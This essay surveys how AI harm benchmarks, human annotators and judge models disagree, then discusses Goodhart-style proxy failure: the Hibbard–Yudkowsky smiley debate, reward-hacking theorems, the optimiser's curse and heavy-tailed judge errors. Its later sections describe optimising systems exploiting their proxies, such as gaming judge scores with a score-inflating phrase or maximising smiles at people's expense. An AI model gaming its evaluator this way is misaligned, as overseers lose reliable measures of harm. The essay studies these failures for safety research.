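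The JailbreakBench scorer's results varied least across prompt sets, with a mean standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict rule about specific details. A strict rule does make a test more stable, but the scorer's low rate of harmful ratings also leaves less room for variation. It may also be missing the same vague but harmful answers every time.

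Scorers with different thresholds could still rank the models in the same order. They agreed at the extremes, where Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, the order depended heavily on the test. One finance model moved across nine positions, and two others moved across six. Two benchmarks could therefore disagree about which of two mid-ranked models is safer.

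### How far people agree

Human verdicts are the obvious standard for checking a scorer, but people also disagree with each other. The percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure of agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. On R-Judge, a safety benchmark for AI agents, always answering "unsafe" scores better than five of the models tested, according to *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026).

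*Cohen's kappa* corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters each call 10 of 100 answers harmful. If they chose at random at those rates, they would both say "harmful" about 1 answer and "safe" about 81, so pₑ is 0.82. If they actually match on 92 answers, κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually call values around 0.5 moderate and values above 0.6 substantial.

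Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, worked with disabled people to define twelve categories of disability harm. They collected 525 answers from three models, and two annotators with personal experience of disability labelled each answer harmful or safe. Kappa averaged only 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. The annotators disagreed on 143 answers, or 27 per cent. Agreement was lowest for pity (0.09) and for erasure, which means ignoring a disability where it matters (0.18). It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping.

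A fifth person settled the disputed answers, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which put the overall harm rate at 23.6 per cent. The rate would have been about 13 per cent if that person had called them all safe, and about 40 per cent if all harmful. The three models nevertheless stayed in the same order with or without the disputed answers. The annotators also ranked the categories of prompt almost identically by harmfulness, although one annotator's median rating was 2 out of 5 and another's was 4. Some of their disagreement is probably about how bad something must be to count as harm.

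Agreement can be much higher. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, two annotators judged whether 500 items were harmful and agreed on 94.4 per cent, with a kappa of 0.82. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) also studied disability in *Harm is not Universal*, but they gave experts a list of six visible faults to look for in generated images. For images of people with dwarfism, the list included showing adults as children or as fantasy characters. Kappa was 0.97 for these images and 0.65 for images of blind people, so the subject alone does not explain the low agreement in DisaBench. An explicit list of visible faults makes agreement easier, but whoever writes the list has already decided much of what counts as harm.

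In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three causes of disagreement: annotators may misunderstand the task, the policy may be unclear, or people may hold different values. They analysed 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, even though the task was to judge the model's reply, which was safe. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, which the policy neither allowed nor forbade.

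Judging a prompt alone often gives a different result from judging it together with its answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged 1,050 prompts together with their answers and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66. The existing labels, which covered the prompts alone, matched their verdicts 57 to 61 per cent of the time, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.24. Most mismatches were malicious prompts that had received safe answers.

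An unclear rubric caused most of the disagreement between raters in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, a medical study by Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026). Two Hausa speakers rated 128 answers in English and Hausa. They agreed on 82.8 per cent of the harm verdicts, but kappa was only 0.22, which implies that they would have agreed on about 78 per cent by chance. Nearly all of the 22 disagreements concerned garbled or evasive Hausa replies to medical emergencies. One rater looked for harmful content, while the other considered what would happen to a patient who needed urgent advice and did not get it. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether failing to help someone can harm them. Gabriel and colleagues then adopted a rule that such replies are harmful only in emergencies, which reduced the smaller models' measured harm rate in Hausa from 38 to 25 per cent.

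High agreement may also reflect easy cases. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) argue that safety datasets contain too many clear-cut examples. They chose 150 mostly borderline prompts and had 100 people rate each one from 0 to 100. People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. On this set, the yes-or-no verdicts of WildGuard, a trained safety classifier, had an average error of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for random guesses. Yes-or-no verdicts are bound to match graded ratings poorly, but WildGuard's probabilities were only slightly better, with an average error of 0.36.

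### How far judge models agree

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models to mark the same answers on six criteria. One set of 300 questions asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Another set of 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The table gives the English-language results as *Krippendorff's alpha*, which works like kappa but allows any number of raters. The percentages are raw agreement.

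| Question to the judge | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does the model refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

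For advice, the judges agreed on safety no more than chance would predict. One reason is that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other five judges rated most of them safe. Part of the disagreement is therefore about policy, and averaging the six verdicts would hide it. A single dissenter can also lower alpha sharply. If five judges passed every answer and the sixth failed every one, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would agree, but alpha would still be below zero.

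Judge models can be swayed by surface features, and they can also give inconsistent verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi translation of one answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which lacked them too.

Other comparisons give similar results. Oesterling and colleagues found that every pair of five judge models disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of answers about drugs and weapons. Trained classifiers do not agree much better. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard and WildGuard reached a kappa of 0.66, but a third classifier, ShieldGemma, reached only 0.47 with one of them and 0.48 with the other. ShieldGemma flagged fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime and more about chemical and radiological weapons. Because of such differences, the developers of Qwen3Guard, another classifier, added a third label, "Controversial", for cases where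 the verdict depends on the policy (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

### Which kinds of harm the measures agree on

A test has *convergent validity* if its results resemble those of other tests of the same concept. It has *discriminant validity* if its results differ from those of tests of different concepts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked both for ten harm categories, using a method that Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, published with Donald Fiske in 1959.

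The criterion compares two correlations for each category. The first measures how similarly different benchmarks rank the 13 models on that category. The second measures how similarly a single benchmark ranks the models on that category and on the others. A category meets the criterion if the first correlation is higher. Otherwise, a model's rank for, say, privacy depends more on which benchmark is used than on privacy.

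| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Meets criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | no |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | no |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | no |
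| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | no |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | no |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | no |

Only four categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, the small gap between physical harm, which passes, and malware, which fails, could easily be noise. The criterion is also hard to meet when the harms really are correlated. An abliterated model will comply with requests for fraud and malware alike, which raises the correlations in the second column even if every test is good. But correlated harms cannot explain the last three rows, where benchmarks disagree about categories with the same name. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by label, so the prompts may concern different things. They treat the analysis as exploratory.

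Measurements are most consistent for concrete acts and dangers visible in the text, such as help with fraud, sexual content and instructions that could cause physical injury. Human annotators in DisaBench also agreed relatively well about physical harm. Agreement is poor where the judgement depends on who is asking, what they will do with the answer or how a community sees itself, as it does for privacy, political campaigning, regulated advice and pity.

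It is harder to tell how well raters agree on hate and violence. The judge models had an alpha of 0.60 on safety for violence and similar subjects, but most of the answers they marked were refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to mark. Human annotators who sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral reached a kappa of 0.50 in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). Judges agree most about whether a model refused, but a model can refuse and still cause harm, as the medical emergencies show.

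Even where the category of harm is clear, classifiers can miss many cases. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested classifiers against the official rules of online platforms and found that they caught, on average, only 48 per cent of violations on social media.

Two tests can also agree completely and both be wrong. Xu and colleagues ran two general-purpose image classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, on 2,400 generated images of blind people and people with dwarfism. Both classifiers passed every image. Disability experts found that 32 per cent of the images of blind people and 38 per cent of the images of people with dwarfism broke guidelines developed with those communities.

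## The general argument from ordinary agreement to failure

Suppose a harm test had none of the faults that Khan and Hadfield-Menell found in real benchmarks, and matched the verdicts of informed people in every ordinary case. There is a general argument that it would still fail once a system searched hard enough for outcomes that score well. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The proxy agrees with intuitive judgement on the ordinary cases.
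2. Many different tests agree on those cases and differ elsewhere.
3. A capable system can reach cases elsewhere.
4. Search favours cases where the proxy scores high and the concept does not apply.
5. So strong optimisation of the proxy tends to end in such cases.

A high score here means a good result on a measure of something people want, such as happiness or harmlessness. For a harm test, the cases in premise 4 are harms that the test misses.

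### Which premises could be false

Premise 1 is empirical, and designers can partly check it. If a test makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen ordinary cases, its error rate on such cases is probably below 0.3 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence limit). This check doesn't cover other kinds of case. Harm tests in actual use often have much higher error rates, but a proxy that already fails on ordinary cases gives no reason to reject the argument's conclusion.

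Premise 2 follows partly from counting. Suppose people have judged 10,000 of the 1,048,576 cases that twenty yes-or-no features can describe. Each of the other 1,038,576 could be harmful or harmless, so 2 to the power of 1,038,576 different tests fit every verdict so far. As a matter of logic, more than one test will fit unless people have judged every case. This does not show that the designer's proxy is one of the wrong tests. Nearly all the rival tests sort the unjudged cases arbitrarily, and no sensible learning method would produce them. A method that generalises as people do might arrive at the right test or something close to it, but whether it does is an empirical question.

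Whether premise 3 is true depends on the system and its surroundings. It is false for Weld and Etzioni's disk planner if the planner can only archive and delete files, because it then has no way to empty a file while keeping its name. The premise is much more plausible for a system that can write any text or build new kinds of object.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also its least secure premise. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, states the premise in general terms. Let V be what people value and U the measure that stands in for it. An option can have a high U because V is high or because U overestimates V, so a search for high U tends to find overestimates. The article acknowledges that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions, and it includes a counterexample from Garrabrant. If U and V follow a two-dimensional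 bell curve and are positively correlated, the option with the highest U will probably also have a high V, and picking it is still the best strategy. Premise 4 can therefore fail when the errors are modest compared with the real differences between options, and the statistics of selection determine when this happens.

Premises 3 and 4 explain why the failure happens. Premises 1 and 2 explain why nobody expects it, since many tests that go wrong elsewhere would also have a good record on ordinary cases. Even if all four are true, they show only that failure tends to happen, and the argument doesn't specify how much search it takes or how bad the result will be.

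### Machines trained on human happiness

The best-known illustration is Hibbard's proposal, in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), to use human happiness to teach good values to machines far more intelligent than people. He thought this would be safer than rules such as Asimov's laws, because rules are always ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, which would be positively reinforced when people were happy and negatively reinforced when they were not. Hibbard himself foresaw one way the proxy could fail, warning that a machine built to maximise average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

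In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used this plan as an example of technical failure. He asked whether the recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

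Rough numbers show why the search would go that way. Ten billion people each smiling 100 times a day would produce 10¹² smiles a day. If a molecular smiley took a million atoms, a single gram of carbon would make about 5 × 10¹⁶ of them, or 50,000 times as many. Arbital points out that smiles look like a good proxy because making people truly happy would produce more of them, but that the largest possible number of smiles involves no happiness.

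Hibbard (2006) objected by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by smileys. Hibbard added in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that the scenario was contradictory, because it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites several writers who share the objection and hold that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence.

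### Telling cases apart and classifying them

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replies that Hibbard conflates two abilities. A program can easily tell a smile from a smiley by comparing the pixels. Deciding whether both belong in the category "smile" is a different problem, because the pixels don't determine the answer.

He imagines an AI whose training data contain three smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. It later encounters a fourth smile, some galaxies, some molecular-scale factories and some molecular smileys. One rule classifies only the fourth smile as a new positive example, while another also includes the smileys. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and more computing power will not determine which one the programmers wanted. This is premise 2 applied to smiles, and it removes the contradiction that Hibbard saw, because an AI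 using the second rule can know exactly what a smiley is made of and still classify it as a positive example.

Yudkowsky also tells a story that he could never trace to its source and that may not be true. In it, Army researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 100 of empty forest. They trained a neural network on half of them, and it classified the other half without a mistake. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second half of the photographs could not expose the error because it had the same pattern of weather as the first.

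Hibbard gave his best reply later in the email exchange. He argued that people also learn categories from limited examples, yet mostly agree with each other. He therefore expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to classify as people do, provided it was reinforced for agreeing with them when it learned categories. People clearly agree about molecular smileys. By this time he had replaced hard-wired recognition with a two-layer design, in which one set of processes keeps learning what happiness is from people's agreement and another learns behaviour that brings it about.

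This is a good answer to the counting argument, because people evidently settle on much the same rule despite countless rivals. It is a weaker defence of the 2001 plan, in which simple machines learn the category and more capable machines inherit it unchanged. A later machine's reward still depends on the old rule, whatever the machine comes to understand about smiles. Yudkowsky (2006) made this point by email when he wrote that nobody hands the AI its code to look over and return if it is wrong, because "The AI *is* the code." Correction would also come too late, because a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody has reason to teach it that they don't count.

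The two-layer design avoids the inherited rule, but human agreement then becomes the proxy. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. This again assumes that the AI has learned the wrong category, this time for agreement. People still disagree about whether modern language models refute this part of his case.

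### A perfectly learned smile

Yudkowsky's second claim is that maximising smiles would be a mistake even if the AI learned to classify them correctly. Suppose its concept covers every facial expression that Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, Yudkowsky writes, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies.

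The five-step argument covers both claims, but the gap between proxy and target differs. In the first claim, the learned category differs from the category "smile", while in the second, "smile" differs from happiness. More training data, such as a picture of a molecular smiley labelled "not a smile", can narrow the first gap. No collection of labelled smiles can close the second gap, because the labels already identify smiles correctly.

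A test for harm can detect the wrong thing, or it can detect what its designers intended and still miss harm. A classifier might learn to detect violent words when its designers wanted it to detect dangerous instructions. Even a classifier that detects dangerous instructions flawlessly can miss other harms. Suppose a child mentions to a chatbot that her mother's boyfriend hurt her arm, and the chatbot only helps with her homework. The classifier would pass that reply.

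Hibbard answered the second claim as early as 2003, when Yudkowsky raised the possibility that a machine trained on expressions of happiness would drug people or replace them with tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind would develop a rich model of happiness that included a loving family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends. He gave the example that he values a simple signal, the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet has never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard evidently values his wife as well as the sound. He believed that any truly intelligent AI would enrich its simple values in the same way, and his evidence was that human babies do. That leaves open whether a machine built to maximise a signal would come to care about what the signal represents.

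Hibbard's later position is closer to Yudkowsky's. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he accepts that his 2001 proposal might lead an AI to alter people so that they express more happiness. He proposes that the AI should instead rate possible futures by people's current values. It would learn a model of each person and use it to score simulated futures from 0 to 1. The AI would then gain nothing by changing people's values later. This removes one way to exploit the proxy, but it assumes that people's current values are enough to rate futures unlike anything they have known.

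### Cases with no settled verdict

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced an idea he called *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. William Kneale suggested the usual English name, *open texture*, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). As Margalit explains it in *Open Texture*, the idea is that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can envisage all the situations. Waismann's examples, which Zeifert calls extravagant in *Rethinking Hart*, include a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears and radioactive gold. A word can have open texture even if people have agreed about every case so far.

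*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* raises the objection that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The difference affects whether a proxy for harm can be wrong about a strange case. If "harm" already does or doesn't apply to the case, and people merely didn't foresee it, the proxy can be wrong. If nothing yet determines whether the word applies, the proxy's classification is neither right nor wrong, and people will have to decide what to say.

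Yudkowsky uses the real case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Suppose an AI learned the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that divide people over Schiavo played no part in labelling the pictures. The AI could not work out from the pictures whether ending her life support was murder. Hibbard's appeal to consensus does not help here, because he expected an AI to agree with people only where they agree with each other.

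Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) extends the point to whole moral outlooks. He starts by observing that the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip, even though the two kinds of strength are closely correlated. Measures of happiness show a similar pattern. Scandinavian countries come top when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Two people with different concepts of happiness may therefore disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier. Yet both will say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and they might agree on 99.9 per cent of such questions without noticing that their concepts differ.

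The same can happen with harm. Let p be the physical injury that a plan causes and e the emotional distress. Suppose Ann judges harm by 2p + e and Ben by p + 2e. In ordinary cases injury and distress occur together, and whenever p = e, Ann and Ben give identical scores. A planner then searches for the least harmful plan and finds two candidates. Plan A causes no injury and nine units of distress, while plan B causes five units of injury and no distress.

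| | Plan A | Plan B | Less harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 2p + e | 9 | 10 | A |
| Ben: p + 2e | 18 | 5 | B |

A planner that used Ann's formula would choose A, which Ben thinks is more than three times as harmful as the alternative. Ann and Ben could have agreed about ordinary cases for years without any sign that they would disagree about this one.

Alexander thinks the comparison with arm and grip strength understates how far moral systems diverge. Someone with an exceptional grip still has a fairly strong arm, but a universe converted into euphoric nervous tissue, which a simple utilitarian might want, is an abomination from a religious point of view. He prefers to compare moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the region. He finds the same conflict in himself, because his own moral sense amounts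 to following all the lines at once, and any destination far down a single line seems repugnant to him.

Alexander limits the problem to people who, like him, think that morality has to do with human conceptions of it. He says that anyone who believes in moral facts independent of those conceptions can "just do the thing that's actually ethical". He seems to overlook that a designer who believes in such facts still needs a test for them. Ordinary cases on which all the candidate theories agree will not show which theory is true.

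Unsettled cases weaken premise 4 in one respect. Everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not happy, so a search that ends there has clearly failed. But if people have no verdict on a case, nobody can say that the concept fails to apply to it. The search has only reached a case where the proxy gives a definite score that people cannot confirm, which is still a serious problem for a harm test.

### When a proxy can never be exploited

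Even if every way a system might behave has a true value, so that no verdicts are unsettled, almost every proxy can still be exploited. Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward.

A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that the policy can expect under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the total under the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

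J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

π has the higher proxy reward, but π′ has the higher true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the reward functions are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but the proxy never scores one set of rooms above another that has a higher true value.

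That second proxy is safe only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also act at random. Under policy π it cleans just the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. Under π′ it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. The proxy reward of π′ is 0.5 and its true value is 1.5, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward.

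The main theorem generalises this. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities. The set of all policies is one such set. If two reward functions are unhackable on a set like this, either they rank all its policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy in it the same value.

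The proof relies on expected reward being a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Each frequency is multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, and the results are summed. If policies are treated as points whose coordinates are these frequencies, each reward function rises steadily in one direction, like a tilted plane. When two planes tilt in different directions, some short step goes up one and down the other, and in an open set of policies every sufficiently short step is available. For example, if the true reward is x + y and the proxy is x, raising x by 1 and lowering y by 2 increases the proxy by 1 and reduces the true reward by 1. There is no such step only if the planes tilt in the same direction or at least one is flat.

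On any set of this kind, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Designers can rarely meet that condition, because a proxy that ranked every policy by its true harm would be a complete measure of harm, and they use proxies because they have no such measure. It doesn't help to consider only policies that come close to the best possible score, or only those that nearly always take the same action in the same state, because both sets still contain open sets, as Skalse and colleagues show.

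The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that there is then an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's condition, requiring that the policies not all lie on one straight line on the map. Along a straight line, a reward function can only rise in one direction, rise in the other or stay flat, so a proxy that isn't constant must either fully agree with the true reward or completely reverse it. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, and finding it requires knowing the true reward. For example, if a clean kitchen were worth 3, the proxy that ignores the kitchen would be hackable even for a robot that never acts at random, because the proxy would rank cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2) above cleaning only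 the kitchen (true value 3).

These theorems support premise 4 less than they may seem to. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the loss and however unlikely the system is to find the pair. The definition also covers harmless behaviour. For example, a robot rewarded for washing dishes could in theory solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, earning a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than a reference policy does.

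## How selection finds a proxy's errors

A system's chance of finding the cases where its proxy can be exploited depends on how hard the process selects, how the proxy's errors are distributed, and whether the proxy is used as a target or as a limit.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

In *best-of-n* selection, a system draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For example, a language model writes 1,000 answers to a request, a judge model scores each one for harmlessness, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. A larger n means more optimisation pressure.

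Researchers usually express this pressure as a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved a system from its unselected behaviour. Let Q(x) be the probability that the model writes answer x when nobody selects, and P(x) the probability that x is the answer the system keeps. Then

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0.

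We can calculate the figure for best-of-n by giving each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of unselected answers that score below it. Without selection, every rank is equally likely. The best of n candidates has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats, so selection typically makes the winning answer about 370 times as likely as it was before.

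Several papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives one of two answers, one good and one bad, with equal probability. Best-of-n keeps the bad answer only if all n candidates are bad, and the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close when the model rarely repeats an answer, as is probably true of long texts. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is too high by at most 0.002 nats for n = 1,000.

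### The optimiser's curse

A proxy whose errors average zero for every candidate can still overestimate, on average, the candidate it ranks highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options whose true value is 0. The estimate of each option's value has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who believes it will be disappointed by that amount on average. The figure rises to 1.03 for four options and 1.54 for ten.

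*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the same thing happens with any unbiased estimates. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B is the same option whatever the estimates turn out to be, and its estimate is unbiased, so its error averages zero. A's error therefore averages zero or more.

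The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the overestimate from the 0.22 given in the original paper. Errors shared by all the options also matter less. A judge model that scores every answer two points too high still ranks the answers correctly.

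Suppose candidate answers differ in quality. Let G be an answer's true harmlessness and X the judge's error, so that the judge's score is M = G + X. If G and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, M has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, by a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, so the highest M averages √2 × 3.24, or about 4.6. G and X contribute equally to M, so on average each supplies half of the highest score. Selecting the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers therefore raises G by only about 2.3 on average.

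| Candidates | KL divergence at most (nats) | Winner's score M | Winner's true value G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Selecting on G itself would have given 3.24 with 1,000 candidates, so the judge's errors reduced the possible gain by about 30 per cent. The winner is still much more harmless than a typical answer and keeps improving as n grows, so the proxy has not failed here, even though the score is misleading.

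When some estimates have larger errors than others, choosing the highest can lead to a real loss, not just disappointment. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each and five others are worth −$20 each. The estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. The highest estimate belongs to a bad action about nine times in ten, so the chosen action is worth about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 on average for one picked at random. A judge model could have the same problem if its scores were most erratic for strange texts and those texts were also the most harmful.

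Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving less weight to less reliable estimates. Suppose the chooser starts by expecting an action to be worth −$5, with a standard deviation of $15. An estimate of $96 with a standard deviation of $100 then shrinks to about −$3, while an estimate of $12 with a standard deviation of $2 stays near $12, so the chooser picks the good action. This works only if the chooser knows how unreliable each estimate is. Arbital warns that a search over very many options would be expected to find any flaws in those reliability figures too.

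*Goodhart's curse* is Yudkowsky's term for the combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law. For Smith and Winkler, the true value is whatever an unlimited analysis would find, so more analysis reduces the error. Yudkowsky is concerned with errors in the definition of the goal, which more analysis does not reduce. Let T be the target that programmers formally give an AI, U the AI's current estimate of T, and V what people actually value. As the AI learns more, U approaches T, but T gets no closer to V. Suppose T counts an answer as harmless if a panel of readers would call it harmless. A system that understood the readers better would predict their verdicts more accurately, including those on answers that fool them.

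### Light and heavy tails

The judge's errors did limited damage in the table because large errors are rare when errors are normally distributed. Such an error is about 110 times less likely to exceed 5 than to exceed 4. If the probability of exceeding x were 1/x³ instead, an error above 5 would still be about half as likely as one above 4. Statisticians call the tail of a distribution *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light* otherwise. Formally, X has a heavy tail if, for every t > 0, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases.

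The tails of G and the error X determine how much of a very high score is likely to be error. Suppose an answer scores 10. If G and X are both standard normal, an even split of five points each is about 70 billion times as likely as G = 0 and X = 10, because one enormous value is much rarer than two fairly large ones. If X has the 1/x³ tail and G is still normal, G = 0 and X = 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split.

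*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models optimisation as accepting only options whose score reaches a threshold t. It proves what happens in the limit as t rises, when G and X are independent.

- *Light-tailed error.* If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) falls to zero, as it does for normal errors, and G has no upper limit, the average G of the accepted options grows without limit.
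- *Heavy-tailed error.* If X has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and G's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t, the average G of the accepted options returns to the average of all options.

They call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although it leaves people no worse off than if nobody had selected. With independent errors, the average G of the selected options can never fall below that level, because a better option always needs a smaller error in its favour to reach the threshold. But the average can fall a long way from its peak. Suppose G is again standard normal and a judge reports it exactly, except that one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality, contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score.

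| Candidates | Chance that at least one contains the phrase | Winner's average G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1.5 |

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 makes the result worse, which is proxy failure, even though the judge's score has a correlation of 0.95 with G across all answers. The result recovers slightly at 10,000 because about ten candidates then contain the phrase and the best of them wins. A bonus of fixed size would eventually stop mattering, because even larger searches would find excellent answers that also contained the phrase. With a heavy-tailed error, however, there is always a rarer phrase with a bigger bonus, so the result may not recover.

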